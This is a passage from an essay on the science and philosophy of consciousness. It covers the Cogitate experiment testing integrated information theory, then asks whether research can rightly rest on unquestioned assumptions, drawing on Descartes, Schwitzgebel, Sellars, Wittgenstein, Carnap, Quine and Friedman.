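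### The Cogitate experiment and the charge of pseudoscience

In practice, researchers have tested the theory through its implications for the human brain. The Cogitate collaboration compared it with global workspace theory in an experiment with 256 people. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the rival predictions. Tononi and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, a leading supporter of the workspace theory, both co-wrote the paper.

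The results appeared in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Volunteers looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would carry information about an image for as long as the volunteer saw it, and would stay synchronised throughout. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when the image appeared and another when it vanished.

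Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image, as integrated information theory predicted, but the researchers didn't find the lasting synchronisation the theory also predicted. The second burst predicted by workspace theory was largely missing. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that poor equipment can't explain this, since the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the images appeared. The collaboration declined to name a winner.

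The missing synchronisation counts against integrated information theory, because supporters had predicted that synchronisation would occur. But the experimenters didn't calculate Φ, and the prediction depended on several assumptions about the brain as well as the axioms. Supporters could give up one of those assumptions and keep the axioms. A successful prediction would have been equally indirect evidence, since a rival theory could also locate human vision at the back of the brain without identifying it with Φ. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests planned on mice and non-human primates.

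Early news of the Cogitate results had already started a dispute. SelfAwarePatterns' *Integrated information theory as pseudoscience?* (2023) recounts that the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming objected to how the science media had portrayed the results. In September 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. Critics repeated the charge in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, and Tononi and colleagues replied there. Closer to Truth's *critiques of integrated information theory* argues that such criticism doesn't by itself disqualify the theory, and notes that multiverse theories in cosmology face similar complaints.

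The theory's supporters announced a prediction, helped to test it and published the failure, so "pseudoscience" is a poor description of the theory. The critics have a stronger case about the grid of logic gates, since nobody knows of an observation that would show whether it has experiences. *Integrated information theory* (2026), a review of the debate, traces the theory back to a simpler hypothesis, that the brain activity underlying experience is both integrated and varied. The complexity index is also based on this hypothesis. Researchers can test it in people, and accept it, without believing that Φ is experience or that a grid has any.

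## Can a framework rest on something no one may question?

Supporters of integrated information theory call its starting point, that experience exists, irrefutable. Gamez starts from the assumption that healthy adults have experiences, which he says nobody can prove. It sounds unscientific to build on a statement that nobody questions, but that depends on why nobody questions it. There are at least four possible reasons:

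- *Certainty.* Anyone who thinks the statement is bound to be right, as with "I am thinking".
- *Convention.* People made the statement true by deciding how to use a word, as with "a metre is 100 centimetres".
- *Presupposition.* A certain kind of inquiry can't begin without it. A historian dating a letter takes for granted that the world existed before last Tuesday.
- *Prohibition.* People who doubt the statement get punished or ridiculed.

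All four can seem to apply to "experience exists" because people use the sentence to mean different things. Someone who means that she is having an experience now can be certain of it. A psychologist who means that his volunteers have experiences is presupposing something that could be false. We use the word "experience" by convention, but the convention doesn't cause anyone to have experiences. Someone who says that only a fool would doubt that other people are conscious may be right, but hasn't given a reason to believe it.

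It is easy to move from one meaning to another without noticing:

1. Nobody can doubt that experience exists.
2. Research on consciousness assumes that experience exists.
3. So nobody can doubt what research on consciousness assumes.

The first line is true only of the thinker's own experience, while the second is about other people's, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

### What Descartes could not doubt

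Descartes (1641), in *Meditations on First Philosophy*, looks for a single thing that he can't doubt. Philosophers call his argument the *cogito*, after the Latin for "I think, therefore I am", though he used that phrase in other works. Here he reasons roughly like this:

1. Suppose that everything I see is false, that my memory deceives me, and that I have no body or senses.
2. Suppose even that a very powerful being is doing all it can to deceive me.
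3. It can't deceive me unless I exist.
4. So "I am, I exist" is true whenever I say it or think it.

He is also certain that he *seems* to see light, hear a noise and feel heat, even though he may be dreaming.

This conclusion is strong but covers very little. Descartes accepts that it holds only while he is thinking. The eighteenth-century physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg objected that Descartes could claim only that thinking was going on, much as we say that there is lightning without supposing that somebody is producing it.

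The argument also leaves open most of what a researcher would want to know. A drowsy man and a man with a toothache can each be certain that he is having an experience, but that certainty doesn't measure the experience or show what it depends on. Descartes asks whether the body he has supposed not to exist might be the same thing as the self he is sure of, and answers that he can't yet tell. (He argues later in the book that mind and body are distinct, but he needs further premises, including some about God.) As for other people, he looks out of the window and sees hats and cloaks that could be covering machines driven by springs, and he *judges* that there are people underneath.

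An experimenter watching a volunteer press a button is in much the same position. Suppose that in one possible world everyone has experiences, and in another everyone except the experimenter is a zombie. "I am having an experience" is true for him in both, so he can't use it to work out which world he is in. Yet a perfect measure of other people's experience would give different results in the two worlds. To build any public measure, he needs a further premise that connects experience with something other people can observe, and the *cogito* doesn't supply one.

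Reason (2016), in *Consciousness is Not a Physically Provable Property*, argues that no physical process could provide Descartes's kind of certainty. Suppose a process in a woman's brain answers the question "Am I conscious?" A faulty process might answer "yes" even if she weren't. To be sure hers isn't faulty, she would need a second process to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on without end. Since people are certain that they are conscious, Reason concludes that some mental processes don't depend on physical ones, and that a person's brain must violate the conservation of energy when they consider whether they are conscious.

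Reason doesn't report observing any such violation, and admits that the regress would affect a non-physical process just as much. More plausibly, our certainty doesn't come from a check at all. Reason accepts this too, and calls it knowledge by acquaintance, but thinks no physical system could have it. A physicalist needn't agree. The regress does apply to a consciousness meter, because the process that produces its reading could go wrong. But the same is true of a thermometer, so researchers can measure things without Descartes's kind of certainty.

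### Mistakes about one's own experience

Schwitzgebel (2007) argues in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* that people make large mistakes about their current experience, even when they think about it calmly and carefully. He thinks Descartes had it almost exactly backward when he concluded that he knew his own mind better than he knew anything else.

His best example is vision. Our eyes pick up fine detail only in a central region about as wide as a thumbnail at arm's length, yet many people looking at a desk think they see a fairly wide area of it clearly all at once. You can test this by staring straight ahead and slowly bringing a playing card in from the side. Most people are surprised at how close to the centre the card has to be before they can tell a jack from a queen.

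The card shows only that people overestimate what their eyes can do, and their experience might still be clear across a wide area. Schwitzgebel therefore asks people to attend to parts of the scene they aren't looking at directly. Most eventually say that their experience becomes much less clear just a few degrees from the centre, and that they were wrong before. He suspects that people go wrong because they check whether each object is clear, first the stapler and then the pen, and move their eyes to it as they do so.

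This evidence comes from informal conversations, and Schwitzgebel worries that he may have browbeaten people into agreeing. But if the area of clear experience is wide, those who changed their minds are wrong now instead of earlier. Either way, they made a serious mistake about something they were attending to at the time.

Experts disagree too. In 2002, a group of philosophers spent a week of a summer seminar discussing whether thinking has its own kind of experience, beyond mental images, inner speech and feelings. At the end, seventeen said it did and eight disagreed. Some of the disagreement may have been about words, though Schwitzgebel doubts that this explains the split.

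Schwitzgebel finds it hard to believe that both sides are right and simply have different experiences. Human feet vary, but they all have skin on the outside and bones on the inside. If everyone were right about their own experience, people with similar eyes and brains who do equally well on vision tests would have to differ far more in their experience than in their feet.

He also challenges Descartes's claim about seeming. Like Dennett, he points out that "seems" often expresses only a judgment. But even when we use it to describe an experience, as when we say that one line in an illusion "seems" longer than another, we can get the description wrong. Someone who is told that the vertical line in a cross may look longer than the equally long horizontal one can be unsure whether it looks longer to her.

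None of this shows that people could be wrong about having experiences. A woman who misjudges how much of her desk looks clear is still having a visual experience. Schwitzgebel doesn't deny this, and Closer to Truth's *Schwitzgebel's Unreliable Introspection, Indeterminate Boundaries, Metaphysical Humility* describes him as a robust realist about experience. He grants that "I'm thinking" is true whenever anybody thinks it, and that "I'm conscious" may be as well. But he points out that this sort of infallibility is easy to achieve. "I'm speaking" is true whenever someone says it aloud, and "I'm holding two flags" is true whenever someone signals it in semaphore. Smithies (2013), in *On the unreliability of introspection*, accepts that Schwitzgebel makes a compelling case that introspection is unreliable, but denies that this undermines a broadly Cartesian theory of knowledge in the way Schwitzgebel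 claims.

The reply succeeds if "experience" has a modest meaning. It doesn't support belief in the private, indescribable qualities that illusionists reject, because that belief is already about details. It also helps little with measurement, because experimenters want to know whether a volunteer saw the disc and how clearly, and she can be wrong about both.

The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars raised a different doubt in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He attacked what he called the "Myth of the Given", the idea that we know some things simply by having experiences, and that this knowledge can support all the rest without needing any support. Philosophers often present his argument as a dilemma. A bare sensation, such as a patch of green in someone's visual field, isn't a claim, so it can't be a reason to believe anything. "This looks green to me" is a claim, but a person must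 already know a good deal to make it. Sellars imagines John, who sells ties in a shop with new electric lights. John calls a tie green, then takes it outside and finds that it is blue. He learns to say, indoors, that it *looks* green, which he can do only because he knows something about how lighting affects colour.

Likewise, nobody could think "I am having an experience" without having learned the concept of experience. Descartes can answer that he had to learn the concept to have the thought, but that he doesn't need his teachers' testimony to know the thought is true. This seems right about the bare claim that he is having an experience. But Sellars's objection still largely holds against anyone who hopes to build the rest of our knowledge on such claims alone.

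### Doubts need something to turn on

Even if researchers can't be certain that other people have experiences, they may be entitled to presuppose it. Ludwig Wittgenstein explored this kind of presupposition in notes he wrote shortly before his death in 1951, which were published in 1969 as *On Certainty*. He was responding to the philosopher G. E. Moore, who claimed to know, for example, that he had a hand and that the Earth had existed for many years. Wright (2004) explains in *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer* that Wittgenstein wanted to separate knowledge, which we reach by inquiry, from the certainties we rely on to inquire at all.

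Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard (2024), in *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty*, explain why Wittgenstein thought we can't doubt everything. He argued that doubt needs grounds, just as knowledge does. A man who wondered whether his hand existed would have as much reason to wonder whether he knew what "hand" meant, and then he couldn't express his doubt. "The game of doubting itself presupposes certainty," Wittgenstein wrote. He compared the things we leave undoubted to the hinges on which a door turns.

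Our certainty that other people feel pain is a good candidate for a hinge. When a child falls over and screams, her father picks her up without inferring that she is probably in pain. Norman Malcolm, a friend of Wittgenstein's, thought we are certain that people can be in pain even without a visible injury. He thought this certainty shows in how we treat them, and that we didn't reach it by reasoning. An experimenter who asks a volunteer whether she saw the disc shows a similar certainty. If he seriously doubted that she had ever seen anything, there would be little point in asking.

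Philosophers disagree about what hinges are. Moyal-Sharrock thinks they are rules, neither true nor false, that people usually show in what they do rather than state. For example, a patient who told her doctor that her sore hand was a hand would only puzzle him. Kusch (2015), in *A branch of human natural history*, compares hinges to units of measurement, which are more or less practical rather than true or false. On his reading, their authority comes from a community that agrees to use them.

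This is hard to accept about other minds. A unit can be useful without being true, but if other people are zombies, the father is wrong about his daughter, however useful his reaction is. Pritchard notes a related complaint, that philosophers seem to have agreed with the sceptic once they admit that our reasons rest on commitments we have no reasons for. Moyal-Sharrock replies that this lack of reasons is not a failing, because no inquiry could supply reasons for everything it relies on. That may excuse the experimenter from proving that his volunteers are conscious, but it gives him no evidence that they are.

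Hinges can also change. Wittgenstein compared them to a riverbed, which guides the water but can shift over time. One of his examples was that nobody had ever been to the moon, which stopped being true in 1969, the year his notes were published.

They are also of little use in disputed cases. People don't treat octopuses or chatbots in the settled way they treat a crying child. Someone who asks whether an octopus feels pain is raising an ordinary doubt, and we can't answer it by pointing to what everyone takes for granted.

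### Starting points that people choose

Carnap (1950) argues in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* that to talk about a new kind of thing, people need a *framework*, a set of rules for making and testing statements about it. Within a framework, they can ask *internal* questions, such as whether there is a piece of paper on the desk or a prime number greater than a hundred, and answer them by looking or calculating. An *external* question is about the whole system, such as whether physical objects or numbers are real at all. Carnap thinks external questions are really about whether to use the framework, though they look like questions of fact, so the answer depends on how simple, efficient and fruitful the framework is.

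In research on consciousness, one rule might be to accept a healthy adult's report unless there is a particular reason to doubt it. Whether a volunteer saw the disc on the twelfth trial would then be an internal question. Whether other people have experiences at all would be an external question, and researchers would only need to decide whether talking about experience was useful. If it was, they would have a reason to continue, but Carnap would not count its usefulness as evidence that experience was real.

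Carnap's view is more convincing about numbers than about pain. If a patient is paralysed but awake during an operation, whether she is in pain doesn't depend on how the surgeons choose to talk. Carnap calls an external question a pseudo-question unless both sides can agree on what evidence would bear on it, and no public evidence could decide whether she was a zombie. But anyone who has been in pain knows what it would be for her to be suffering, so the question seems meaningful even if nobody else can settle it.

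Still, Carnap thinks it is harmful to forbid a way of speaking instead of testing how well it works, and says that such prohibitions have held science back. This counts equally against behaviourists who would ban talk of experience from psychology and anyone who would ban attempts to do without such talk.

W. V. Quine rejected the line between framework and fact. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he compared our beliefs to a web that touches experience only at its edges. When a prediction fails, we can change almost any part of the web to restore the fit, and "no statement is immune to revision", not even a law of logic. Carnap explained Quine's position as the view that there is no sharp boundary between accepting a language and accepting a claim made in it. Bird (2003) argues in *Carnap's internal and external questions* that Quine's criticisms leave Carnap's central points untouched.

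Quine's claim is compatible with the *cogito* because the two are about different things. Descartes can't be wrong about existing while he thinks he exists. Quine's claim is about which statements people might give up as their theories change. A medieval patient could be certain that she felt dreadful and describe this as an excess of black bile. Doctors later gave up the theory of bile without denying that such patients felt dreadful. Similarly, scientists might one day replace the concept of experience with a better one without making what we now call pain hurt any less.

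Michael Friedman tried to keep the idea of a framework while accepting that people can revise it. He started from Hans Reichenbach, who argued in 1920 that Immanuel Kant had conflated two meanings of "a priori". One is that a principle is fixed for ever, and the other is that scientists need it before they can test anything else in a theory. Reichenbach rejected the first and kept the second.

In *Dynamics of Reason* (2001), Friedman applied this to Newton. To test Newton's law of gravity, astronomers have to calculate how the planets should accelerate, which requires calculus and Newton's laws of motion. Without the laws of motion, the law of gravity makes no predictions to test, so they are more than what Quine might call beliefs that physicists were reluctant to give up. Einstein still replaced them, and physicists had good reason to follow him, partly because his theory gives nearly the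 same results as Newton's at low speeds and in weak gravity.

Friedman's account fits research on consciousness better than Carnap's. The assumption that reports vary with experience plays a role like that of the laws of motion, because without some such link, brain recordings can't be used to test theories of experience. Kleiner's revisable class of conscious organisms is a similar starting point. If Friedman's comparison holds, a better framework should also explain why the old one worked as well as it did. For example, a theory that overruled some reports would have to explain why reports are usually reliable in easy cases, such as when a large picture appears on an empty screen.

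But calling something a principle doesn't make it secure. In *Einstein for Everyone*, Norton warns that the search for principles can create an illusion of certainty. He thinks several principles associated with relativity, including one that Friedman relies on, have done more to obscure the foundations of Einstein's theory of gravity than to explain them.

### Is the method circular?

Critics may still complain that researchers assume consciousness in order to study it. Some reasoning of this kind would be circular:

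1. Assume that healthy adults are conscious when they say they are.
2. A brain index turns out to be high when healthy adults say they are conscious.
3. The index is high in this healthy adult.
4. So science has shown that healthy adults are conscious.

The conclusion only repeats the assumption, and testing more volunteers wouldn't help. Zombies would produce the same agreement between the index and reports just as often as conscious people would, so finding that agreement gives no reason to prefer the assumption to the hypothesis that the volunteers are zombies.

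But the second line isn't circular. Researchers could have found that no index agreed with reports, or that an index that worked under one anaesthetic failed under another. They can make such discoveries within a framework and use them to judge how fruitful it is, as long as they don't count the assumption itself as a discovery.

Researchers can also compare the framework with rivals that make different predictions. If volunteers' reports were random, for example, they wouldn't agree with brain recordings, bets or later memories. The zombie hypothesis can't be tested this way, because it makes the same predictions as the ordinary view.

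Norton describes a kind of reasoning that may help here. Suppose everybody who walks down a dark hallway stumbles at the same place. A fold in the carpet is much more likely than each person happening to have some peculiarity that makes them stumble there. When many similar events could have either one explanation or many unrelated ones, we usually have reason to prefer the single one.

A woman who talks about pain because she has felt it could infer that other people with similar brains feel it too, since they talk about pain in much the same way. It would be odd if her words came from experience and theirs came from something else. This is a good reason to reject the zombie hypothesis, but it isn't proof, because she has only her own case to start from and the argument assumes that her pain is part of why she talks about it. If experience has no effects, she would need some other reason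 to think that similar brains come with similar experiences.

Comparing frameworks also requires some agreement about what they are for. Kusch discusses Wittgenstein's imaginary people who price a pile of wood by its length and width, ignoring its height. Kusch takes Wittgenstein to lean towards the view that there is no neutral way to decide which standard of accuracy is correct. But if two buyers both want enough wood to last until spring, the one who ignores height will be worse at predicting how long a pile will last. Researchers can compare measures of consciousness in this way if they share an aim, such as predicting what patients will remember. Comparison is harder if the aim is to find out whether a patient who will never be able to speak is suffering, because nobody can check the answer later.

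### Telling an assumption from a dogma

Quine also pointed out that people can hold on to any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs. So an assumption's survival doesn't show that it is a good one. Norton gives a cautionary example from physics. H. A. Lorentz believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, which had its own state of rest. To explain why no experiment could detect motion through the ether, he held that moving objects shrink and moving clocks slow down by exactly the amount needed to hide it. He also had to assume that forces he knew little about would all help to hide it. Einstein predicted the same observations without the ether's state of rest. Some philosophers concluded that Lorentz's claim that this state existed was meaningless. Norton thinks the claim made perfect sense, but that nobody had a good reason to believe it.

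Five questions help to tell a working assumption from a dogma:

1. Do its supporters state it openly as an assumption?
2. Can they describe results that would lead them to limit or replace it?
3. When they explain away a failure, can anyone check the explanation separately?
4. Can other researchers work from a rival assumption and get a fair hearing?
5. Do its supporters leave it out when they list what they have discovered?

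Experimenters often assume that a volunteer's report is a good guide to whether she saw a masked shape. Gamez states an assumption of this kind openly, but many experimenters don't. Researchers have found limits to it, since fines can change what people report and different rating scales can give conflicting answers. If a volunteer denies seeing a shape and the researchers say she forgot it, they can test this by asking other volunteers sooner. They can also work with a rival assumption, and some philosophers trust performance more than reports.

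The assumption is weaker on the second question if we ask what would make researchers give it up completely, since reports from healthy adults are their main evidence. But Sellars thought that science is rational because it corrects itself and "can put any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once". In the same way, researchers can question one type of report while relying on others, and then question those in turn.

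The fifth question is the easiest to get wrong. A research team that trusts reports may say that its index has identified conscious adults, when the index has only matched what those adults said. The team's trust in reports would become dogma if it also insisted that no sincere report could be mistaken, or dismissed every conflict with an excuse nobody could check.
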